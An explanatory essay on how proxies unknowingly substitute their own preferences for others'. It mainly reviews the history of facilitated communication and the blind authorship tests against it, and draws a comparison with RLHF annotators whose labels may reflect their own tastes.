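# How human proxies substitute their own preferences for those of the people they represent

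## Speaking for others, and what facilitated communication is

People often speak for someone who cannot speak, or whom nobody has asked. Relatives tell doctors what an unconscious patient would want, politicians say what their voters think, and paid raters tell AI companies which answer a chatbot's user would prefer. They can report their own opinion while sincerely believing it is the other person's. The best-tested case is facilitated communication (FC), in which a helper physically supports a disabled person who points at letters or types. An experimenter can show the two people different things and check which one the answer describes.

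*Keyboard Helps Autistic Youths Find Their Voices, Advocates Say* (Viadero, 1992) describes a May 1992 session at the Grafton School, an American residential school for severely disabled children. Psychologists had labelled the typist, 17-year-old Bernard, autistic and measured his IQ at under 25. Before FC, he had three hand signs, for "please", "bathroom" and "help". He typed on a Canon Communicator, a hand-held keyboard that prints the words, while his speech therapist, Julie Hunt, kept her index finger under his wrist. The device printed an unsolicited greeting to a visitor: "MY NAME IMS DBERNARD HOPE I CBAN BE NOF SERVICE."

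Hunt, the helper or facilitator, was sceptical at first. She kept her students on picture boards for a long time because, she said, "I had to convince myself." The feel of their hands pressing toward the letters convinced her, and then so did the things they typed that she did not know. Bernard once typed that he had been swimming over the weekend. Hunt asked whether he had used the kiddie pool or got a new one, and he typed "new one". She didn't believe it, but later learned that staff at his group home had got an empty hot tub and let the residents splash about in it.

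The story is weaker evidence than it must have felt. Hunt's question had offered "new one" as one of two answers, so a guess had an even chance of being right. The weekend swim is harder to explain away, but one correct detail means little unless somebody also counts the errors. Bernard's classroom teacher tried to type with him for eight months and gave up. Supporters of FC attribute such failures to a lack of trust. A sceptic would expect them too, because no sentences would appear if the teacher wasn't supplying the letters. James Mulick, an Ohio psychologist, told Viadero about a childhood Ouija board that had impressed him until he noticed that "it was misspelling the same words I did".

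### Proxies, signals and substitution

A proxy gives answers or judgements on behalf of someone else, the represented person, whose preferences the proxy claims to report. A facilitator would reject the label of proxy, since in theory a facilitator only steadies the other person's wrist. Whether the facilitator is right depends on authorship, meaning which of the two people determined the content of the message.

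A preference signal is a rating or choice used as evidence of what a person wants. Bernard would have to leave Grafton at 21, and in an interview his keyboard printed a plan for afterward: "MKEEP LIGFE INTERDESTINFG HAVE FAMIMK GET MARRDIDED." A social worker who arranged his adult life around that choice would be using it as a preference signal. Substitution occurs when the proxy's own knowledge or preference appears in an answer that is taken to be the represented person's.

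Unlike a liar, a proxy who substitutes their own view for another person's does not know they are doing it. Janyce Boynton, an American speech trainer, facilitated for a 16-year-old autistic girl until a blind test with pictures showed that Boynton had written all the answers. "You just didn't realise it," she says in the BBC's *Tool promised to help non-verbal people*, and she believes that most facilitators are sincere. Their sincerity is therefore poor evidence of who wrote the answers, and asking proxies to be honest can reduce lying but not substitution.

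Substitution also differs from random error, such as when a tired hand hits the wrong key or a rater misreads a question. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. Substitution pushes each answer toward what the proxy knows or wants, so a thousand answers from the same proxy only make the wrong result look more certain.

A paternalistic proxy knowingly overrides the person's preference. For example, a carer might know that Bernard wants to swim but take him to the library because it is safer. If an inspector asked what Bernard had wanted, the carer could say. A proxy who has substituted their own preference for Bernard's could not, because they mistake their preference for his.

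### Crossley, Biklen and the theory of a hidden mind

Rosemary Crossley, an Australian disability advocate, developed FC in the 1970s while working at St Nicholas, a Melbourne institution for people with multiple disabilities. In 1977 she began supporting the upper arm of Anne McDonald, a 16-year-old with cerebral palsy whom staff believed to have a profound intellectual disability, while McDonald pointed at magnetic letters. Within weeks the pointing produced whole sentences and fractions, although McDonald had no formal education. According to the BBC, Crossley wrote at the time that she did not know whether she was "subconsciously manipulating [Anne] or imagining her hand movements". The institution's head paediatrician wanted independent testing before he would endorse the idea. McDonald left at 18 to live with Crossley, typed with other facilitators, and took a humanities degree. Her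 mother never believed any of it, saying "I asked her questions and got nowhere."

Crossley then brought the method to the DEAL Communication Centre, a clinic that opened in the Australian state of Victoria in 1986, according to *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities* (Simpson and Myles, 1995). She and her colleagues reported that 90% of the people they saw with severe communication disorders had difficulty using their hands, which made sign language and standard devices hard to use. Physical support was reasonable to try for them. Extending it to autism was a bolder step, and Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, brought that idea to the United States. He saw the method in Australia in the late 1980s, introduced it to the Syracuse public schools and published an enthusiastic article in 1990. He and his staff trained more than 1,500 facilitators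 in the two years to June 1992.

Biklen theorised that many autistic people have intact language and normal intelligence concealed by a movement disorder, which he called global apraxia. Frontline's *Prisoners of Silence*, an American television documentary from 1993, summed up the claim as intelligent minds "imprisoned in bad bodies". According to the theory, a hand on the wrist or elbow smooths out jerky movements so that the person can type the words they already have. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* (Heyworth, Chan and Lawson, 2022) gives the proponents' account of the facilitator's job, which is to stabilise movement, hold back impulsive typing, help the person to start, and provide emotional support and help with attention. The original aim was to move the physical support from the hand to the shoulder as the typist improved, and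 eventually to remove it.

Supporters disagreed about how many people the theory applied to. Biklen's hunch was that it applied to the "vast majority" of people with autism. Bernard Rimland, who directed the Autism Research Institute and had promoted the technique under another name, guessed 10 to 15 percent.

Apraxia, if it is real, explains why a child who can read might fail to type, but not how the child learned to read. Howard Shane, who ran a communication centre at Boston Children's Hospital, was struck by the grammar and spelling that facilitators were reporting, and Frontline showed autistic children of five and six whose typed sentences contained no mistakes. Biklen answered that children pick up reading from labels in classrooms and from *Sesame Street*, and wondered whether autism itself might sharpen attention to words. Reading was also part of the programme for many children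 on Bernard's campus. Still, defending the apraxia theory now required a second hypothesis about how the children had learned to read.

It also relied on testimony from the typists. Biklen thought a great virtue of FC was that one could ask the typists themselves what was going on, and he reported one person's explanation that the support "helps me by slowing me down". If such an explanation came through a facilitator, it is evidence only to someone who already believes the typist wrote it.

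The same difficulty affects preferences. Biklen had long argued for teaching disabled pupils in ordinary classrooms, and he told Viadero that autistic students, typing through facilitators, wanted to go to school with non-disabled classmates, live independently and join in mainstream activities. They may well have wanted all of that, but a facilitator who had just attended a Syracuse workshop might have wanted it for them too, and readers could not tell from the typed text whose preference it expressed.

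Biklen and Crossley opposed testing authorship by experiment, arguing that a test would show the typist that the facilitator doubted them. Biklen also called it "the humane thing to do" to treat people as competent even without outward signs of it. This argument has some merit, because wrongly presuming incompetence can leave a capable person without schooling or conversation for life. But crediting typists with messages they did not write also harms them, because it puts somebody else's wishes on record as their own. Blind tests have since pointed overwhelmingly to the facilitators as authors. Heyworth and colleagues dispute this interpretation and blame anxiety, unfamiliar test conditions and researchers' assumptions about disabled people.

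### Letterboards, and devices that people work by themselves

In later variants of FC, the helper usually doesn't touch the typist. In the rapid prompting method, which Soma Mukhopadhyay developed for her autistic son, the instructor holds up a board of letters and the student points. According to *Rapid Prompting Method*, a 2018 position statement from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, the instructor teaches a small piece of information and immediately asks about it, beginning with a choice between two written answers and working up to spelling. The instructor keeps the student going with spoken, visual and tactile prompts, such as tearing paper. Promoters of FC say that it releases existing abilities, whereas promoters of rapid prompting say that it teaches new ones very quickly.

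Spelling to Communicate is closely related to facilitated communication. Roberts, Hardesty and Zane, behaviour analysts who reject the method, explain that a "communication regulation partner" reads aloud a lesson on a topic that interests the speller, such as dogs or marathon running, and pauses to ask questions, which the speller answers on a letter board. They add that the partner often guides the speller's hand or wrist as well.

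In FC, the helper can move the person's finger to a letter. A helper who holds a letterboard instead of the hand can still influence the choice of letter by moving the board. ASHA notes that instructors often do move it, and that people can make such movements without being aware of them. There was much less evidence on letterboards than on FC, however. In 2018 ASHA could find no study that had tested authorship in rapid prompting, so it based its objection on the lack of proof and the method's strong resemblance to FC. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) makes the same distinction and supports neither method in its *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, which its board re-adopted in May 2026.

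None of this applies to communication aids that people operate by themselves. Specialists group these aids, from picture boards to speech-generating computers, under augmentative and alternative communication. Shane's centre in Boston fitted people with switches that they worked by winking, raising an eyebrow or puffing on a straw. A user with severe cerebral palsy can compose a sentence that way, with nobody else's hand near the controls, and a synthesiser speaks it. ASHA's companion statement, *Facilitated Communication*, also exempts independent typing without a facilitator's influence.

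Communication is facilitated, whatever the device, if another person could be affecting the choice of letters. Bernard's Canon Communicator would have been an ordinary aid if he had used it alone. Touch isn't always required, since Heyworth and colleagues count a facilitator's presence as a possible form of support. Tim Chan, an Australian doctoral student, types with his mother's hand resting lightly on his shoulder, after some twenty years of fading her support. He calls FC "a lifeline". He has never taken a blind test, and when his mother told the BBC that some unconscious cueing was possible, she said, "I don't know."

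### How human feedback trains an AI system

Stand-ins of another sort help to build chatbots. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next words across a huge body of human writing. That makes it fluent, but it will reproduce the harmful parts of what it has read along with the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of correcting this, according to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, whose outline of the process is simple:

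1. Annotators, people whom developers pay to label or compare AI outputs, rank several answers to the same prompt.
2. Where several annotators have judged the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any possible answer a score.
4. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

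The reward model can score answers annotators never see, so a habit they share can affect the scores of far more answers than the ones they judged. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but the annotators' role is the same.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, states the aim as acting in accordance with the user's intention. But the comparisons used to train the model came from hired labelers. Labelers also did the main evaluation, rating answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result measures the labelers' preferences, and the customers who wrote the prompts may not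 have agreed.

Suppose a customer asks for a condolence note to a colleague. The labeler sees two drafts, one long and warm, one short and formal. The labeler doesn't know the colleague and has no way to ask. The labeler picks the warm one, perhaps because they would like to receive it themselves, and the choice enters the training data as a sign of what the customer wanted. Something similar can happen in safety testing, where a red-teamer, a person who probes an AI system for harmful behaviour, sometimes plays the part of a kind of user who is not present.

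Collecting more labels does not average such quirks away when the labelers share them, though developers usually assume it does. If the labelers as a group like warmer notes than the customers do, more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the labelers' taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard practice as assuming one stable probability that people prefer one response to another, and treating disagreement between raters as noise around it.

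Some RLHF labels may not reflect anyone's preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from cues in the wording. In two RLHF datasets, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An annotator can therefore bias the data without having a preference of their own to substitute for someone else's.

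It is sometimes appropriate for annotators to give their own preferences. Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. An annotator may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or hold a share of authority as one member of a representative group. Annotators in the third role are supposed to answer for themselves, much as voters do, and so are those who supply evidence as members of a representative sample. Substitution becomes possible when the question is about someone else, as in Coyne's example of asking whether "most people would find this offensive", or when developers treat a personal answer as the user's.

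### Relaying and predicting

A facilitator claims to relay a message from a person who is present, while an annotator usually predicts the wishes of a person who is absent. This difference determines what counts as evidence about each.

A facilitator is supposed to relay a message without adding to it, so a typed answer containing something only the facilitator knew is itself evidence of failure. An annotator has no message to relay and must draw on private experience to predict what a user wants, often successfully. Drawing on that experience is a fault only when the two want different things and the label reflects what the annotator wants. The failures of facilitated communication therefore show that a proxy can be wrong about whose view an answer contains without feeling any doubt, but not that annotators predict badly.

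The two cases also need different checks. An experimenter can test Bernard and Hunt by showing Bernard a picture that Hunt has not seen. The customer for the condolence note is not in the room, so anyone checking the note first has to find the customer, or people like the customer, and ask them.

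## Blind tests of who writes the message

In nearly all blind tests of facilitated communication, the experimenter gives the typist information that the facilitator lacks, then checks whether it appears in the typing. Researchers call this a message-passing test. It works whether the facilitator's influence passes through a hand, a drifting letterboard or a glance, because the experimenter checks only whose knowledge ended up in the answer.

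### Keys and cups

Suppose a typist and a facilitator sit side by side, with a screen that lets each of them see only their own picture. The facilitator can still support the typist's wrist. The experimenter mixes three kinds of trial:

- **Matched.** Both people see a key.
- **Mismatched.** The typist sees a cup and the facilitator sees a key. Neither knows that the pictures differ.
- **Facilitator absent.** The typist sees a cup while the facilitator is out of the room. The facilitator then comes back and supports the typing.

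| Typed answer | Matched | Mismatched | Facilitator absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEY | Either person could be the author | The facilitator is the author | Probably the facilitator's guess |
| CUP | A mistake by one of them | The typist is the author | The typist is the author, barring a lucky guess |
| MUG | A mistake by one of them | Probably the typist, who missed the exact word | Probably the typist, who missed the exact word |
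| Nonsense or nothing | The session isn't working | Undecided | Undecided |

A right answer in a matched trial is not evidence of who wrote it, but matched trials are needed as a control. They show whether the pair can name pictures in that room, on that keyboard, with an experimenter watching. If the pair can, but fails whenever the facilitator lacks the answer, stage fright or a bad keyboard can't be the whole explanation, because either would have caused errors in the matched trials too.

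Mismatched trials, in which the facilitator and the typist see different pictures, are the most informative. A blank or a wrong word after the facilitator has been out of the room has many possible causes. The typist may have forgotten the picture or never known the word, or the facilitator, aware of not knowing the answer, may have become tense and stopped helping properly. In a mismatched trial, the facilitator thinks they know the answer and behaves as usual. If the typed word is KEY, it names the facilitator's picture, which the typist never saw. A frightened or forgetful typist might type nonsense, but would rarely name that picture by luck.

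One trial proves little, so experimenters look for a pattern across several. Suppose a pair does ten trials in which the facilitator and the typist see different pictures. If all ten answers named the facilitator's picture, that would show the facilitator was writing them, and if all ten named the typist's, that would show the typist was. Seven answers naming the facilitator's picture and three naming the typist's would arguably be the most interesting result. The facilitator would be writing most of the answers, but something from the typist would be getting through, and it would be worth finding out how to get more through.

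### The experiments of the 1990s

One of the first American tests took place at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff had taken up FC in 1991 and were using it with 25 autistic people. Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published the results in 1993. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a detailed account on an FC critics' website, quotes them as starting "with every expectation" of finding some objective evidence for the method. The researchers picked nine facilitators who firmly believed in FC and 12 typists who could reliably type at least single words with support. Nine of the 12 typists reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The facilitators got the typists used to the room beforehand, encouraged them throughout and gave them breaks.

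A T-shaped screen let the experimenters show the typist and the facilitator different pictures of everyday objects. In some trials only the typist saw a picture, and typed either with the facilitator's support or without being touched. In others both saw pictures, sometimes the same and sometimes different. Professionals at the centre who were unfamiliar with FC judged the answers. In 180 trials they found no clearly correct response to the typist's picture. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) notes that the pairs named the picture when both had seen the same one, so the 180 trials can't include those.

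The wrong answers are more damaging to the claim that the typists wrote the messages than the lack of right ones. Some were unintelligible, and some were correctly spelled words unrelated to the typist's picture, which could have come from anyone. But others named the facilitator's picture, and when the two pictures differed, these were the only correct labels typed. Wheeler's team acknowledged that twelve people is a small sample but still called the result "uncontestable proof" of facilitator control in these pairs.

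The O.D. Heck typists were experienced, but Eberlin, McConnachie, Ibel and Volpe, also in 1993, studied people who were just starting facilitated communication (FC). They tested 21 autistic people without FC, then with it, and then with it again after 20 hours of training. In both facilitated tests, the facilitators could neither see nor hear the questions. During the training, some facilitators reported that participants had abilities nobody had known about, but none of the 21 showed any such ability in the blind tests before or after the training.

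According to *Controlled Studies*, a list of experiments on the same critics' website, Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) tested seven people with developmental disabilities and five facilitators, in familiar pairings and a naturalistic setting. They varied how the typists could respond, and stopped a session if the typist seemed anxious. None of the seven produced a valid message in any response format, and the researchers concluded that anxiety and avoidance did not explain the failures.

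In 1994 David Felce summarised nine evaluations, including the Wheeler and Eberlin studies. According to *Systematic Reviews*, a companion list on the critics' site, all nine found that facilitators were shaping the messages without knowing it. None reported any sign that the facilitators had noticed a problem, and psychologists later studied why in the laboratory.

### A whole town's FC users

In all these studies, researchers chose whom to test, so a believer in FC could always say they had missed the people who really typed their own messages. To address this, Saloviita and colleagues found two schools that regularly used FC in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people and tested all 11 pupils who used it. The pupils were between 7 and 15 and had been typing for one to three years, usually in full sentences. Based on the typing, school staff thought six of them had normal or even superior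 intelligence.

The schools chose the facilitators they considered most successful. The tester was the school's own speech therapist, who had worked with all the pupils before. She used no screen, in case it felt strange. Instead, she held the page where the facilitator couldn't see it or asked the facilitator to close their eyes. The pupils' tasks included naming objects and pictures, describing pictures and reading words. In the reading task, the pupil and the facilitator each got a slip, and only four of the 15 slips had the same words for both.

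Saloviita and colleagues could not validate facilitated communication (FC) for any pupil or facilitator. When the facilitator didn't know the answer or couldn't see the keyboard, the whole group produced only three correct or partly correct answers, according to *Controlled Studies*. Two pupils who could already write short words without anyone touching them did worse with FC than without it.

Four of the 11 sometimes seemed to resist facilitation by pulling away, spitting or kicking. The researchers guessed that fatigue caused the resistance that cut some test sessions short, but noted that several pupils reportedly resisted FC during ordinary school days too. Kicking is hard to interpret as a sign of what a pupil wanted, but it clearly came from the pupil, unlike anything typed in those classrooms.

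### The tests that some people passed

A few studies did report successful communication. Crews and colleagues (1995) tested eight people with speech pathologists who had practised the method for at least nine months. Six communicated nothing. Two seemed to communicate some messages, but the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations. Hirshoren and Gregory (1995) counted 192 responses from 22 people and found two that FC might explain, but two out of 192 could easily be luck.

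Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) are harder to dismiss. They recorded about 3,800 attempts by 43 students in ten classrooms over six weeks. In each attempt, a student saw a randomly chosen word while the facilitator was out of the room. The facilitator then came in and asked the student to type it. They concluded that some FC users can pass accurate information under controlled conditions. They also suggested that users need a lot of practice with the test itself, which might explain why so many had failed in briefer experiments.

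Critics answer that the facilitators weren't really blind. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a series of posts on the critics' site, objects that the researchers gave the facilitators open access to the test material. Leaving the room while the student sees a word doesn't help much if the facilitator has a good idea of which words might come up. If a facilitator knows the answer will be one of eight pictures, pure guessing would produce at least two hits in ten trials more than a third of the time. A longer list makes lucky guesses rarer, but a facilitator who knows the list can also complete a word from a stray first letter, and would sincerely feel that the student spelled it.

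Cardinal's team compared facilitated typing with baseline phases before and after it, but had no mismatched condition, in which the facilitator would have had a competing word in mind. Their data therefore can't separate a student's answers from a facilitator's lucky or half-informed guesses.

There is some evidence against the practice hypothesis. Eberlin's participants failed after 20 hours of training. In Simpson and Myles's study of 18 autistic people, answers improved over time mostly when the facilitator knew the question, and were uniformly inaccurate when the facilitator didn't. But neither study gave people six weeks of practice on one test. Repeating Cardinal's design with an open vocabulary and mismatched trials would settle the matter and wouldn't be expensive.

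Simon, Toll and Whitehair reported in 1994 that FC seemed to work for one person with a moderate developmental disability. When they tested that person again in 1996, none of the FC messages passed the test. The person got everything right when describing the same sort of thing by handing over picture cards, and preferred the cards to FC.

### Four reviews

Before taking a position on FC, the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication commissioned a systematic review, in which reviewers search the literature by fixed rules and state in advance what sort of study counts. Ralf Schlosser, an augmentative-communication specialist at Northeastern University, and colleagues published it as *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014). They judged authorship only from experiments, and set aside descriptions of typed text, interviews and personal accounts. They found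 "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" and concluded that FC "has no validity".

Four years later Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, looked for more recent studies. They screened 134 papers and kept 18, none of which was an experiment. Three were qualitative studies that supported FC, but their authors had not first checked who was typing. The other 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The case against FC therefore still rests on experiments done by 2014.

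Letterboards needed a separate review because the instructor usually holds the board rather than the person's hand. In *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019) searched 108 studies that mentioned rapid prompting and found none capable of showing that it works. None of the studies had used a message-passing test.

Schlosser's group has since repeated the search. They found 5,856 publications that mentioned rapid prompting or its variants, but no adequate test of authorship in any of them, according to *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, a May 2026 article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The review has now appeared as *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recommend controlled trials, and advise people not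 to start or continue using the methods until such trials have shown that they work.

The figure of 5,856 mostly reflects how wide the search was. The zero matters more, but it means something different from the 2014 verdict on FC. Researchers tested FC many times and it failed, whereas they have hardly tested letterboards, apart from a withdrawn 2018 study of a mother and son that found no authentic communication. The empty review provides no evidence either way, so on its own it would justify agnosticism about letterboards.

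Schlosser argues in *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* that a review that finds no eligible studies shouldn't be read alone, because a closely related method, facilitated communication (FC), has failed and crediting people with words they didn't choose can do them serious harm. That seems right as a guide to practice. More than 100 clinics and schools already teach letterboard methods, according to The Transmitter, and it is reasonable to want one good test before more open. But the claim that science has *shown* letterboard messages to come from the facilitator relies on the results of FC tests, not on tests of letterboard methods.

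### Nerves, lost words and other explanations

Supporters of FC have had more than thirty years to explain the failed tests, and some of their explanations deserve a careful answer.

Test anxiety is the most common alternative explanation for these results. Heyworth and colleagues point to sensory overload, performance stress and the strangeness of a laboratory, and say that studies designed to ease these problems are more likely to confirm that the typist is the author. But typists do well in front of the same stranger in matched trials, when they and the facilitator see the same picture. Anxiety could plausibly make an autistic teenager do badly, but to explain the results it would have to appear only when the facilitator doesn't know what the typist saw, even in mismatched trials, where neither person can tell that the pictures differ. It would also have to make the typist name a picture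 that only the facilitator has seen.

Studies with gentler conditions don't fit the claim either. Montee's team stopped when people looked anxious, and the Finnish pupils worked with their own speech therapist. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who supports research on letterboards, gave anxiety as a reason for leaving message-passing tests out of a 2020 eye-tracking study. Katharine Beals, a critic, wondered in The Transmitter why the headgear participants wore in that study wouldn't have made them anxious too.

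Biklen suggested another cause, trouble with word-finding. Many people with language difficulties know what a cup is but can't produce the word on demand. This is a good objection to any scoring system that accepts only CUP. But word-finding trouble would lead to answers like MUG or DRINK, or a long pause, in both matched and mismatched trials, and it doesn't explain the answer KEY. Saloviita and colleagues accepted approximate descriptions for this reason, and still found no evidence that the users wrote the messages. The difficulty would also be odd in people who, according to their facilitators, chat in full sentences all day. At O.D. Heck, fluent remarks kept appearing on the keyboard between the picture trials.

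Then there is the insult that Biklen and Crossley saw in any test of authorship. Their objection is about how to treat people, and it could be entirely correct without making any typed message more authentic. There are also better and worse ways of asking. The O.D. Heck facilitators presented the study to their typists as a chance to prove that the typing was "your words, not mine", and all 12 typed that they were willing. (The researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee, since the typed consent might have been the facilitators' own.)

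Not testing who writes the messages also has drawbacks. Wheeler's team pointed out that people were using typed messages to request changes in medication, work and living arrangements. Moving a man to a new home because of something his facilitator typed is less respectful than having him sit through a test with twenty pictures of household objects.

The Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, a newsletter, finds both the theory and the test insulting. Critics often compare FC to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to people's unconscious movements. The newsletter takes this to mean that nonspeaking people understand no more language than a horse does. It also accuses critics of contradicting themselves, because they say that facilitators cue the right letters and also that spellers don't point at the letters their facilitators call out. But both could easily be true,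 since a facilitator could nudge the speller toward some letters and generously misread others. The comparison to a horse is tactless, but it need only mean that small cues can steer a response without anyone intending it, which doesn't settle whether the person being steered understands language.

### Whether the reviewers ruled out the good evidence

Heyworth and colleagues count roughly 40 quantitative studies against FC and more than 100 peer-reviewed articles in its favour. They accuse reviewers of setting criteria that exclude most of the favourable articles. Jaswal made a similar complaint to The Transmitter about the new letterboard review, which left out eye-tracking, movement analysis and studies of writing style.

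The reviewers excluded these hundred studies, and they had good reason to exclude most of them. If a facilitator knows the answer, or might know it, a correct answer is expected whoever is typing, so a hundred such studies are no better evidence of who is typing than one. The same rule excluded the 14 critical commentaries that Hemsley's team found, so those did not count toward the verdict on authorship either.

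Saloviita and colleagues found that, among studies published after 1999, every controlled message-passing test had gone against FC, while every uncontrolled observational study had supported it. Emerson, Grayson and Griffiths (2001) reported failed controlled trials but argued in the same paper, from clinical experience, that the method was valid. The split between controlled and uncontrolled studies is what one would see if facilitators wrote the messages, because uncontrolled studies would not detect their influence. A supporter could say instead that it shows how badly controlled tests suit the typists.

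Eye-tracking and movement data should be judged separately because they are at least meant to measure something about the typist that the facilitator might not control. Whether they do depends on details that the debate over message passing can't settle.

Heyworth and colleagues also think that message passing is a reductive idea of communication, which is a social activity involving two people and their relationship. That is true of conversation generally, but a message-passing test is meant to show which of two people knew about the cup, not how rich somebody's communication is.

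In January 2026, Jaswal and co-authors continued the argument in an invited commentary in *Autism Research*. "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind," they wrote, and they also thought it too early for a randomised controlled trial. In May, Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) responded with a letter, *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) then answered their critics in *Independent typers exist*.

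The title of that reply is a real argument. If some people start with assisted typing and end up typing alone, perhaps the assistance taught them. That would be a good reason to study assisted typing as a teaching method, but it wouldn't establish who wrote the messages during the assisted years. Two of the Finnish pupils could write a little independently. One had the basics before she started FC and the other learned them after about a year of it, and the researchers said they couldn't tell what FC had contributed. Finding out who wrote the facilitated sentences would still have required a blind test.

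### What follows from a failed test

If the typed answer in a mismatched trial is KEY, the facilitator determined that answer. If this happens repeatedly, the facilitator determines this pair's answers to questions of that kind. The test directly covers only the answers it tested, but it also makes the pair's other messages, such as a request to move house or a declaration of love, hard to trust. People had reason to believe those messages because the typing seemed reliable, and nobody can tell by reading them which ones might be exceptions.

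A failed test doesn't show that the typist has nothing to say, or even that they can't read. The person in Simon's follow-up failed with FC but succeeded with picture cards in the same study, so judging them by the FC result alone would have badly underrated their ability to communicate what they had seen. A blank or garbled answer shows even less, since it doesn't identify an author.

One person's failure also does not rule out another's success. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, and the editor who invited Jaswal's commentary, believes that some autistic people may benefit from FC, particularly those who go on to spell independently. He finds the debate too polarised and dogmatic, and wants researchers to use a variety of methods to identify the people FC helps. But he disagrees with Jaswal about the blind test, which he told The Transmitter is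 "a very reasonable strategy", provided enough people take part to reveal a minority for whom the method works.

A rough calculation from the existing experiments suggests how large such a minority could be. Wheeler, Eberlin, Montee and Saloviita, with their colleagues, tested 51 people, and none passed. If one FC user in ten, the low end of Rimland's guess, wrote their own messages, and anyone who did would pass the test, the chance of 51 failures would be less than one in 200. If the figure was one in fifty, the chance would be better than one in three. This treats the 51 as ordinary FC users and leaves out the two unclear cases in Crews's study and the results from Cardinal's students. These numbers rule out Biklen's "vast majority" and make Rimland's guess look very unlikely. Rare exceptions remain possible, and a family that believes it has one could check in an afternoon with a box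 of pictures and someone to shuffle them.

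## Laboratory experiments on why proxies do not notice

A blind test can show that a facilitator wrote a message, but not how the facilitator could sincerely believe that someone else wrote it. To study this, psychologists put ordinary people in the facilitator's position, usually with a partner who was working with the experimenters and had no message to communicate.

### Clever Hans and the ideomotor effect

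*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003), the main laboratory study of why facilitators don't notice what they are doing, takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums and tapped out the answers with a hoof. His trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in 1904. Investigators found that von Osten leaned forward when somebody asked a question and straightened up once Hans had tapped the right number of times. Von Osten vehemently denied cueing the horse, even after the investigators explained how he did it.

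In 1852 the physiologist William Carpenter coined the term "ideomotor" for movements that an idea sets off without any intention to move. Psychologists have used the concept to explain dowsing and the Ouija board, on which players rest their fingers on a sliding pointer that seems to them to spell out words by itself. Early critics of FC applied it to facilitators. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an article on the FC critics' website, gives the example of a facilitator who thinks of the letter A and, without realising it, moves their hand toward the left of the keyboard.

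In 1997, Emiko Kezuka measured the forces involved. She studied J, an autistic girl whose mother supported her typing by touching her hand, shoulder, head or sleeve. Over more than six years, the typing had included letters, poetry, essays and arithmetic. J could press the keys without help but had never typed a message on her own. *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, a detailed account on the same website, describes how Kezuka had the two play a telepathy game in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. In some rounds, instead of touching J, the mother held one end of a rod or ribbon attached to J's little finger, so that Kezuka could measure any force passing along it.

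J's answers were correct when her mother could see the card. Force from the mother's end of the rod kept J's finger from leaving the right key and pulled it back if it overshot. In slowed-down video, J made several quick passes above the keyboard before each press, presumably feeling for the slight change in force that signaled when to drop her finger. Kezuka found the same effect in pairs of non-disabled people. Some of the people receiving cues said their hands felt heavy when they moved past the right answer.

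Kezuka believed that typists learn to follow fainter and fainter cues because facilitators reward them for doing so. She thought an experienced pair might need only a pencil pressed against the typist's back, or no contact at all. If that is right, moving the support from the hand to the shoulder, as Crossley intended, might not reduce the facilitator's influence. It might only show that the typist has become better at following the facilitator's cues. But Kezuka's evidence on long-term typing comes from one girl and her mother, in a set-up with rods, ribbons and electrodes that was very unlike an ordinary session.

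J's mother had years of practice, but beginners can also mistake their own responses for the other person's. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998) taught 40 college students the method with a commercial training videotape. Each student then facilitated for a woman whom the researchers described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but who was actually working for them. All 40 students produced responses that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited her entirely. For 89% of the students, the responses matched information that the researchers had given them, most of which the woman didn't know.

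Burgess's team also gave the students a standard test of ideomotor movement: holding a pendulum, which often swings when its holder merely thinks about it swinging. Students who responded more to the pendulum also responded more as facilitators, which supports the ideomotor account. Information about the controversy over FC did not affect their responses.

### Why small movements are not the whole explanation

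Wegner and his co-authors doubted that ideomotor movements could explain FC, because these movements are usually small and seldom account for long actions with many steps. They also considered dissociation, in which part of the mind controls behaviour outside consciousness. But psychologists usually think only a small share of people dissociate this way, whereas nearly anybody seems able to facilitate.

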